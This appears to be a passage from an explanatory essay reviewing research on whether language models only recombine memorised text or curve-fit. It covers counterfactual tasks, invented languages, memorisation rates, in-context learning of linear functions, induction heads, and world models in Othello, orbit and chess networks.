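Researchers can test the claim about recombination by changing a task so that remembered answers no longer work. Early results favoured the critics. Bender and Koller cite a study by Niven and Kao in which Google's language model BERT did surprisingly well at choosing the assumption behind an argument. But certain words occurred more often with the right answers. Niven and Kao added examples in which one part was negated, so that these words were equally common with right and wrong answers. BERT then did no better than chance. In another study, BERT had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and it relied heavily on how many words the two shared. On examples designed so that this shortcut gave the wrong answer, it did significantly worse than chance.

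A later case involved stories about false beliefs, which psychologists use to test whether a child understands that somebody can believe something untrue. According to Millière, Kosinski found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on such a task, but the model's apparent understanding broke down when Ullman made small changes to the stories. The original stories are also easy to find online, so a model's training data may have included the test and its answers.

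Three studies from 2023 and 2024 applied the idea more systematically. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues changed an assumption in each of 11 kinds of task. For example, they asked models to add in base 9, where each column carries at nine, so 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. The models did noticeably worse on the changed tasks, though usually better than they could have by reciting the familiar answers.

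In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. When GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another, it was right 51% of the time if the message was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time if it was an unlikely one. The decoding rule was the same in both cases, so a program that simply followed the rule would have shown no difference. This is probably the best evidence for the critics, because they could predict the result from how the model was made. But pure recombination doesn't explain the 13%, since guessing would almost never produce an unlikely message.

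*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, altered school arithmetic problems. All the models they tested did worse when only the numbers changed, and much worse when a problem contained an irrelevant remark, which lowered accuracy by up to 65%. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185, perhaps because the numbers in school problems are usually needed for the answer.

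These results come from an earlier generation of models. When McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, it far outperformed the earlier models, especially on unusual versions of common tasks. But it still did better when the answer was a likely piece of text than when it was an unlikely one.

A drop in performance is also not necessarily proof of recitation. Millière notes that people, too, reason more accurately about familiar and plausible subjects, and most people who add well would be slower and make more mistakes in base 9. A drop shows that familiarity helps, but only a collapse in performance when familiar text is of no use would show that a model does nothing except recombine text.

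### Languages that nobody speaks

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) looked for such a collapse. They described invented languages to several models in plain English, without example outputs, and chose rules that conflicted with ordinary text. They collected 50 answers per rule from each model.

One experiment used letter pairs that are rare in English. In the first condition, the models had to write an English story of about 20 sentences. In the second, they had the same task, but the prompt also listed the rare pairs. In the third, the prompt presented these pairs as the building blocks of a new language, and the models had to write a story in that language. If models merely repeated what they had just read, the rare pairs should have been about as common in the second condition as in the third. The table gives the median share of rare pairs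 among all letter pairs in a story.

| Model | English story | English story, pairs listed in prompt | Story in new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

The list alone had a small effect on every model, as one would expect if they were partly parroting. The instruction had a much larger effect. Llama, the only model in the study not trained to follow instructions, barely used the rare pairs in any condition, and its results in the second and third conditions did not differ significantly.

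A critic could reply that a parrot would also make a story from listed pieces. The other experiments are harder to explain as parroting. In one, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to each verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". All five did this at least some of the time, and they chose less closely related verbs when the instructions stressed that the two should be unrelated. In another, they had to translate sentences by combining rules for vocabulary, word forms and word order. In the hardest version, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt, so copying could not help. Some models still gave exactly the right answer on some attempts.

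Zimmerman and colleagues also checked whether the models could have been trained on text containing the answers. They searched eight large collections of training text for 19 distinctive strings from the prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They then tested an n-gram model, built from the same collections, on 12 versions of the translation prompts. Such a model is about as close to a real stochastic parrot as engineers can build, and it picked a next token from the correct answer for only one of the 12.

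Many of the models' answers were wrong, and one measure for the translation tasks required only that the output be closer to the right answer than a random string was. But one good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that models can only recombine surface patterns, and the exact translations provide several. The models tested were also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, whose new mathematical proofs are a much harder test of the same claim.

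Zimmerman and colleagues call their finding "meaning-mediated abstraction", but they mean only that the content of the instructions shaped the answers. Nobody speaks these languages, and the models had no experience of anything the words might describe. Bender and Koller could therefore accept every result and still deny that the output had meaning in their sense, even though the models do more than recombine stored text.

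### How much do models copy word for word?

Models do store some of their training text exactly. Bender and colleagues cite a study in which researchers extracted personal details from a language model and found that larger models were more vulnerable. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini and colleagues gave models the beginnings of passages from their training data and checked whether the models continued them word for word. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Larger models memorised more. Models were also more likely to memorise passages that occurred many times in the data, and longer prompts brought out more of the memorised text.

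A language model can have room to memorise more than this. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and Bender and colleagues put its training text at 570 gigabytes, much of which could have fitted if compressed. Later models have usually been trained on far more text per parameter, so they have room for a smaller share of it. But as with the image networks that learned random labels, the capacity to memorise isn't evidence that a model mainly does so.

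The share of its training data that a model can recite also differs from the share of its ordinary output that it copies. Aerni and colleagues measured the second share in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024). They asked popular chatbots for everyday texts such as letters and tutorials, then looked for passages of at least 50 characters, roughly ten words, that also appeared on the internet. For some kinds of request, such passages made up as much as 15% of the output, and in rare cases an entire answer was already online. Some of the passages were stock phrases, but people given the same tasks produced much less matching text.

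The critics are therefore right that chatbots reuse existing wording more than human writers do. But even in the categories with the most copying, about 85% of the text did not match anything at that length, so word-for-word copying can't be a general account of how chatbots write. They may still borrow more loosely, such as by filling in a familiar template with new names. A search for exact matches would miss this kind of borrowing, and only altered tasks can detect it.

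## What does learning from examples in the prompt show?

The line y = 1 + 2x fits the readings from one sealed pot. For a pot with more gas in it, someone would have to take new readings and adjust a and b again. If a trained network is also a fitted curve, it should likewise be limited to what it has already fitted, because its parameters stop changing when training ends.

Language models can perform a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which a language model completes with "dog" without being told to translate. Opponents of the view that deep learning is only curve fitting cite in-context learning because the model appears to learn without any fitting.

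The French example is weak evidence, because the training text probably contained plenty of French with English translations. The prompt may only have indicated which familiar task the user wanted. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls this retrieval and reserves "true" in-context learning for tasks absent from training. Nobody can list every task in a large part of the internet, so Garg and colleagues built a small case in which they knew exactly what the training data contained.

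### Learning a linear function from a prompt

They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on numbers instead of text. Each prompt had its own hidden rule of the form

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

with 20 coefficients drawn at random. The prompt listed some inputs, each made of 20 random numbers, together with their outputs. The network had to predict the output for one more input. It had 9.5 million parameters and trained on about 32 million prompts, each with new coefficients. The researchers then tested it on rules it had never met.

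We can do the same task by hand with two coefficients. Suppose a prompt gives the output 1 for the input (1, 1) and the output 5 for (1, −1), and ends with the input (2, 1). Then w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ = 5. Adding these gives 2w₁ = 6, so w₁ is 3, w₂ is −2, and the answer is 2 × 3 − 2 = 4. If we swap the two outputs, the coefficients become 3 and 2 and the answer becomes 8. The last input is (2, 1) both times, so no fixed curve from that input to an output could give both answers.

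Least squares finds a rule with 20 coefficients exactly from 20 examples. The transformer's average error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

The network could not have done this by looking up a similar rule from training. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among 32 million stored rules would give an error of about 0.2. They also trained another network on only 10,000 different rules. The best match among those would give an error of about 0.5, but the network did nearly as well as the original.

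They then changed the prompts in ways that training had not included. Least squares would make no error on any prompt in this table.

| Change to the prompt | Transformer's error with 40 examples |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Examples share one pattern of plus and minus signs, last input has another | 0.004 |
| Coefficients three times as large | 0.028 |
| Inputs a third as large | 0.30 |
| Inputs three times as large | 0.58 |

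In the second row, the last input is far from all the examples, so averaging the nearest ones would have done much worse. The last two rows show that the network had learned something that behaves like least squares only for inputs of about the usual size, whereas least squares itself works at any scale.

The same kind of training also worked for decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions. With 100 examples, a transformer had an error of 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program for fitting trees. The comparison favoured the transformer, which had trained on trees of this kind. When the researchers gave XGBoost only the signs of the inputs, the only part that affected the output, its error fell to 0.31.

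### How fixed parameters can learn

Transformers contain components called attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe how two heads can together continue a pattern. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the latest word is "Mrs". One head has already marked each word with the word before it, so "Dursley" is marked "Mrs". A second head, the *induction head*, finds the word whose mark matches the latest word and makes the model more likely to predict it next. The method works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training, so it isn't a stored table of word sequences. It can also mislead the model. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", models with induction heads were worse at predicting the first "Mrs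 Potter".

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In those with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of text. In the same period, the models became much better at using what came earlier in a text. Their loss on the 500th token had been less than 0.15 lower than on the 50th, and the gap grew to about 0.4. A gap of that size corresponds to giving the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Models with one layer can't combine two heads to form an induction head, and they improved little. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough to form an induction head, one-layer models improved too.

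Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together. A later paper, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removed the induction heads from three language models that had to predict artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance, so it probably had other ways to predict the sequences too.

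Some induction heads also match items that are similar but not identical. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found one that helped with lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. About 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the correct type.

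Copying a label from a similar line would not solve the arithmetic problem with two coefficients, but one step of gradient descent can. Start with both coefficients at zero, so that each prediction misses by the whole output. With a step size of 1, the coefficients move by the average of each output times its input:

[1 × (1, 1) + 5 × (1, −1)] / 2 = (3, −2)

The same calculation can produce the answer without ever writing down the coefficients. If q is the last input and there are N examples, the prediction is

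(1/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · q)

where xᵢ · q means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For the two examples this gives 3 and 1, so the prediction is (1 × 3 + 5 × 1)/2 = 4. With the outputs exchanged, it is (5 × 3 + 1 × 1)/2 = 8. The formula is a small kernel machine whose stored examples come from the prompt.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that a simplified attention layer can carry out this calculation. The layer compares the last input with each example's input and adds up the examples' outputs, weighted by the results. Its parameters specify this procedure, which it applies to the numbers in the prompt. They then trained such a layer on tasks with ten coefficients and ten examples, and found that its parameters matched the ones they had derived, apart from a difference in scale. The trained layer and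 gradient descent also got worse in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training.

One step was exact in the hand-worked case only because the two inputs were at right angles and of a suitable length. If the second example had been (1, 0) with the output 3, the rule would have been the same, but one step would have given 4.5 instead of 4. More layers allow more steps. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that transformers with one layer behaved most like a single step of gradient descent. Those with two to four layers were closest to *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares. The researchers could also use the activity in a network's later layers to estimate the coefficients that least squares would have produced.

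Researchers disagree about which algorithm the deeper networks use. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a faster method that also uses how the slope of the loss changes. Von Oswald and colleagues found that deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, and they expect their account to explain only part of what large models do. But at least in these small cases, a network with fixed parameters runs something very like a fitting procedure.

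### Fitting tasks instead of points

Those who think deep learning is only curve fitting can reply that curve fitting also produced the network's ability to learn from a prompt. In the hand-worked case, the network is a fixed function that takes the eight numbers in a prompt and returns one. Engineers fitted this function in the usual way, except that each training example was itself a small data set. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes such training as a way of "learning a learning algorithm" from data.

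This reply is correct about the training. It also suggests that if a fitted curve is reliable only where it has data, a network fitted to tasks should handle new tasks only where training has covered enough similar ones.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested something close to this. They used tasks with eight coefficients and slightly noisy outputs, varied the number of different tasks in training, and compared the network with two ideal strategies. One strategy assumes that the training tasks are the only possible tasks. Suppose the training tasks in the two-coefficient case had been (3, −2) and (0, 1), and a prompt comes from the new task (3, 2), with outputs of 5 and 1. Both old tasks fit these outputs badly, but (0, 1) fits better than (3, −2), so this strategy uses (0, 1) and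 answers 1 instead of the correct 8. The other strategy, ridge regression, estimates the coefficients from the prompt and gets close to 8.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the first strategy and failed on new tasks. With many more, it matched ridge regression. The change occurred between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below this range, more training prompts per task made the network rely more on the tasks it had seen, but above it, more prompts made the network better at new tasks. This improvement is surprising because relying on the old tasks would have given a lower training loss.

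Coverage mattered, as predicted, but the network needed much less of it than a method that matched each new task to a nearby old one. When Raventós and colleagues raised the number of coefficients from 8 to 32, the threshold rose only about fourfold, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that number.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a whole region of tasks out of training. They treated each task's ten coefficients as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained networks only on directions within a certain angle of a chosen one. When that angle was about 120 degrees or more, the network did about equally well in every direction, including those nearly opposite the chosen one, which were almost 60 degrees from any training task. But the missing region was small, because about 94% of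 all directions in ten dimensions lie within 120 degrees of a given one. Networks trained within 45 degrees, which covers less than 1% of directions, showed some ability outside that region but were far from accurate.

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) make the best recent argument that deep learning is only sophisticated curve fitting. They gave the same kind of linear task to ordinary kernel machines, which can't develop new internal representations, and the machines also learned to solve new tasks from the prompt.

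Turnbull and Simon explain this by the order in which a kernel machine fits a complicated function. It first learns the average of the training tasks. It then learns terms that multiply three numbers from the prompt. The gradient-descent formula has terms like these, which multiply an example's output by part of its input and part of the last input. At this stage the machine comes close to the general method. With far more data, it learns finer details that pull its answers towards the particular tasks in training. On this account, the general method is "really just underfitting the memorizing solution", meaning that the machine has not finished memorising the training tasks.

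Raventós and colleagues had checked for this by training a small transformer four times as long. They saw no return to the old tasks above the threshold, but no finite run can rule out a later return. Turnbull and Simon also report greatly delaying memorisation in transformers without adding tasks, by making the existing set more like a sample from a bell curve. This supports their explanation, at least for linear tasks.

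Their result is good evidence that this kind of in-context learning differs only in degree from older fitting. But it also weakens the argument that fitted functions can't learn new tasks, because even an older kind of fitted function learned them here.

### Functions of a kind that training left out

All the tasks in these experiments were linear, so a new task differed from the old ones only in its coefficients. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested a transformer on new kinds of function. They trained it on a mixture of straight lines and sine waves. Given a few points from either, it identified the kind of function and predicted well. Given points from the sum of a line and a wave, it predicted well only if one of them dominated. When both contributed substantially, its predictions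 were erratic and did not follow the examples in the prompt.

The network also failed on waves with extremely high or low frequencies, though it handled frequencies that were fairly rare in training. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 in a billion had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The researchers conclude that in-context learning may depend more on how well the training mixture covers the possible functions than on any general ability to learn.

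In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) came to a similar view after training a transformer on some kinds of function and testing it on others. The transformer behaved as if it had chosen a function of a kind it was trained on and adjusted it to the examples. Least squares has the same limitation. When used to fit a straight line to curved data, it finds the best line but can't switch to a curve.

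This is what we would expect if the deflationary reply were right. These networks learned to fit functions within certain families and had no reliable way to go beyond them. But they were small, with about 9.5 million parameters in Yadlowsky's case, and had trained on only a handful of families, while language models have trained on a vast range of tasks that no one has listed.

### New tasks for large language models

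It is harder to test whether large models can learn entirely new kinds of tasks from a prompt. Yadlowsky and colleagues point out that nobody has clearly defined what counts as a family of natural-language tasks, or what lies between two families. Critics can therefore attribute any success to a similar task in the training text. Researchers can make that explanation less plausible by testing models on invented material, as in the experiments with invented languages.

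Models have done worse on other tests. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models new meanings and patterns that existed only in the prompt. Open models often represented the new meanings internally but had trouble using them to make predictions. The best closed reasoning models available at the time could not use such patterns reliably either.

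*CL-bench* (2026) is closer to ordinary use. Its 1,899 tasks are based on 500 documents or other contexts containing knowledge that should not have been in the models' training data. The best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Much stronger models have come out since, so the figure is a poor guide to what models can do now. Each task also had about 17 checks on average, and a model might fail some of them through carelessness even if it had learned the new material.

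Large models may also carry out new tasks by dividing them up. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) assumes that a model infers which of its training tasks a prompt calls for, so it can never select a task to which training gave zero probability. But an agent can still carry out such a task if it can plan a series of familiar steps that add up to it. Errors accumulate over these steps, however. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 100-step plan succeeds only about 37% of the time.

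Like the networks that learned to experiment by imitating an expert, an agent that plans this way can handle tasks it wasn't trained on. Which tasks it can handle still depends on the methods it has learned.

### What "fitting" still rules out

Calling all of this fitting isn't a mistake, but the word then covers a function that can take five readings from one pot, return a line for that pot, and do the same for the next pot without retraining. The climate modellers, by contrast, had to change their simulation's parameters themselves to make it match the record better.

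Calling a network a fitted function therefore doesn't imply that it is limited to one fixed curve. Any limits depend on which procedures the network has learned and which tasks they work for. Yadlowsky and colleagues found such a limit in the network trained on lines and waves by testing it on sums of the two.

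## Do networks build internal models of what they predict?

Two networks can produce the same answers in different ways. A network that predicts moves in a board game might track where the pieces are, or it might only have learned which moves tend to follow others. If it tracks the pieces, it has at least part of a world model, which is an internal representation of the system it predicts, including the system's current state and how that state changes.

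Whether a network has a world model matters because a network without one might fail as soon as the usual patterns stop holding. Researchers have mostly studied the question in games and simple physics, where they know the true state and can look for it inside the network.

### A board the network never saw

The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters that Li and colleagues introduced in 2022. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if the new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network's training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. It was not given the discs' colours or the rules, but its predicted moves were legal more than 99% of the time, according to *Automatically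 Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025).

Li and colleagues used probes to test whether Othello-GPT tracked the board. At each move, the activity in one layer of the network is a list of 512 numbers. The researchers recorded these lists for many games and trained a probe, a small second model, to predict from them whether a given square was black, white or empty. If a probe is right about games it wasn't trained on, the activity must contain information about that square.

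The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies the numbers by fixed weights and adds them up. When trained to tell black discs from white, linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong, while probes with two layers got as few as 1.7% wrong. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues instead trained linear probes to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's, and accuracy was above 99% from the network's fourth layer on. A black disc belongs to the current player on one turn and to the opponent on the next, and a weighted sum cannot account for that switch.

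Both groups also edited the network's activity. A linear probe gives a direction in the 512 numbers that corresponds to a disc changing from "mine" to "yours". Adding that direction during a game shifted the network's predictions towards moves that would be legal on the edited board, even though the list of moves stayed the same.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained similar networks on mixtures of two games. One mixture combined ordinary Othello with a version in which trapped discs leave the board instead of changing colour. A probe trained on one game could be used to edit the network's internal board in the other nearly as well as that game's own probe. In another mixture, the second game had the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The two games' probe directions looked unrelated at first, but after a rotation their similarity was 0.98 out of 1, compared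 with 0.68 for random directions after the same treatment. The network had apparently learned one kind of board for both games, which is hard to explain if it had only learned which square names follow which.

### Does the network use the board?

A probe can find information that the network does not use. The list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board from a record of the moves alone. This objection applies less to linear probes because they can compute so little on their own. The edits address it more directly, since changing unused information would not have changed the predictions.

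Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a similar standard for language models, under which an internal feature represents something if it helps cause the model's behaviour concerning that thing and helps explain its success. One of their examples is a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said that it was the bridge.

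Other researchers accept that Othello-GPT uses an internal model of the board but doubt that it has learned the game's rules in a general form. A 2024 post by Lin and colleagues, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, described units that each handle one narrow pattern. One unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if someone has just played A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied.

Singh and colleagues searched for such units automatically by trying to predict each unit's activity from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer. They then switched off the units for one pattern that makes a move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell by 0.062 on average when that pattern made it legal, and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. The units therefore help the network detect the pattern, but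 other parts of the network must contribute too.

A network can use many narrow rules and still have a world model. A person writing an Othello program would also check for trapped discs in each of eight directions, and the rules in Othello-GPT work on a representation of the board. But a programmer would write one rule and apply it to every square, whereas the network has learned separate rules for particular places, each of which can be wrong on its own. Cao, Hindupur and Ba found in *From States to Dynamics* (2026) that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during a game and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

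The training data also make a difference. Players can often reach the same Othello board by different orders of moves, and the legal next moves are then the same. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether networks treat such orders alike. As Cao and colleagues report, a network trained on championship games sometimes predicted a move after one order and rejected it after another. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The network trained on random games did not have this problem, perhaps because random play reaches a much wider range of boards. Vafa, Chen and colleagues also tested networks trained on New York taxi routes. The turns these networks predicted were nearly always possible, but the street map implied by their routes included streets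 that do not exist.

Even an accurate internal board is evidence about only one game. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, points out that someone who can use a map may be unable to make one. Two programs could have the same map of six places and find every route equally well. But when given reports about a different set of paths, one might draw a new map while the other keeps using the old one. No test on the old map could reveal this difference, so researchers have to test a network on a new task to find out how it handles one.

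### Giving a network a new task

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this kind, called an inductive bias probe. What a network learns from a few examples depends on its inductive bias, so what it learns shows which inputs it treats as alike. A network with a world model should treat two inputs as alike when they lead to the same state.

In one of their tasks, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and at each step moves right, moves left or stays. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers first trained networks to predict the next step. They then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on 100 labelled sequences. A network that tracks the position should give the same label to any two new sequences that end in the same place.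 The researchers repeated this with 100 sets of random labels to reduce the effect of lucky guesses.

They scored the networks on giving matching labels to sequences with the same end position and on telling different positions apart, with 0 for an uninformative network and 1 for a perfect one. A transformer scored 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both had predicted legal steps 100% of the time, so the difference had not shown up in their original task.

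After a set of small labelling tasks, a transformer trained on 20 million Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. After the same tasks, a transformer with no earlier Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. So training on the game did not make the transformer more likely to rely on the board in a new task.

This result is compatible with the linear probes that read the board almost perfectly, because the two methods test different things. A linear probe can pick out information anywhere in the network's activity, while the inductive bias probe tests which information the network relies on when it learns something new. The networks probably relied on the parts of the board that had mattered for predicting the next move. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some of the discs wrong,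 yet its incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Networks also tended to give similar labels to different boards with the same legal moves.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to the motion of planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse, and could predict its position from that. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet:

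F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Newton's law also applies to things Kepler's ellipses do not cover, such as a falling stone.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the correct force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

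In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers searched for the formula that best matched the network's predicted forces. A light planet's orbit does not reveal its mass, so they included two correct forces from each test system in the training data. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems.

| Sample | Formula that best matched the predicted forces |
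|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not include distance. A search like this returns its best candidate even when nothing fits well, so the network had not necessarily learned these particular laws. But when a simple method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law in every sample. The force could therefore be learned from the right information, but the network had not organised what it learned about orbits in a way that made this easy.

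### Curve-fitter or physicist?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that three features of the network's design caused the failure, and they changed each one.

Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the original network each bin as a separate token, like a word, rather than as a number. Neighbouring bins started out as unrelated as any two words, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover only about 86% of the variation in the true coordinates from the trained network's tokens. Points on a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud, and without accurate positions for two objects, a network can't work out the distance between them.

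They studied this problem further in small networks trained on simple waves. Doubling the number of bins multiplied the error in the learned map by about 2.5, while doubling the training data divided it by about 2.2. They then avoided the problem by giving networks the coordinates directly.

This created another difficulty, because a network that predicts a whole orbit has to use its own earlier predictions as input. Small errors built up, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks that used coordinates predicted orbits more accurately than those that used bins, whatever the amount of training data.

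These networks predicted well but still did not represent the force precisely. The remaining change was to the *context length*, the number of earlier positions the network can use. Under Newton's laws, two positions are enough to predict the next. For example, suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0), in units where the sun's pull at that distance is also 1. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) one time step of 0.2 ago and is now at (1, 0). Moving in a straight line, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull shifts it towards the sun by about 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

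Liu and colleagues then used linear probes to look for forces and for the measurements of an ellipse, such as its length and width. The table gives the share of the variation that the probes could recover.

| Context length | Forces | Measurements of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 positions | about 90% | about 99.8% |

With a long context, the network apparently fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued it, as Kepler might have done, but with a context length of two it computed something very close to Newton's force. Liu and colleagues conclude that simple design choices determine "whether an AI becomes a curve-fitter or a physicist".

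The result is convincing within its limits, but the test was easier than the earlier study's in two ways. First, every sun in their main data set had the same mass, whereas the masses in the earlier study varied by up to a factor of ten. If the sun's mass is unknown, two positions are not enough to predict the next one. Second, they looked for the force with linear probes and did not test whether the network would use it in a new task, which was where the original network had failed. Also, with a context of only two positions, a network could hardly predict the next one well without computing something equivalent to the force, because the three positions together nearly determine the planet's acceleration.

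Even so, gradient descent on the same kind of data produced a good approximation to Newton's force in one kind of network and ellipses in the other. The inductive bias caused the difference, as it did with the networks that copied odd numbers, and the designers already knew which bias would help.

The exchange also partly supports the critics. The networks with long contexts predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two points. An engineer choosing between the designs by prediction error alone would therefore have picked the long-context design, which fits curves.

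Freeborn's work shows the same dependence on design on a smaller scale. Freeborn fitted two systems to Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, the data that Kepler used. One learned Mars's position in the sky as a function of the date. It reproduced the observations but did not reveal the shape of the orbit. The other had elliptical orbits built in. It estimated an orbital period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (how far an ellipse is from a circle) of 0.096. The modern values are about 687 days and 0.093. Most of the credit for the ellipse belongs to the person who built it in, as Freeborn partly concedes.

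### Forcing illegal moves in chess

Average accuracy can also hide gaps in what a network has learned about a game. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) trained 24 transformers on chess games, using six collections of games and four training methods. The networks trained on the largest collections chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in test games. At 99.98%, a network would play 70 moves without an illegal one in about 99% of games.

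They then had each network play black against a program designed to cause mistakes. The program always chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. The table shows how often two networks trained only to predict the next token eventually made an illegal move.

| Training games and test | Opponent playing at random | Opponent seeking mistakes |
|---|---|---|
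| 10 million random games | 67% | 97% |
| 16 million games between people | 11% | about 39% |
| The same network, after 60 random opening moves | 50% | 86% |

The network trained on games between people looked much safer until it had to start from unusual positions. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it was predicting good moves as well as legal ones, which kept its games close to those it had trained on. Many of the networks also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the limit in their training data, although how a knight moves doesn't depend on the length of the game.

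None of the 24 networks was *sound*, which means never making an illegal move in any legal game. This standard is demanding, because a network could have a largely correct model of the board and still fail by making a single mistake. The more damaging finding is that networks made illegal moves even when their activity contained the correct information about the board. In the networks trained on the largest collections, at least 80% of the illegal moves in one type of attack were also illegal on the board that a linear probe read from the network's activity.

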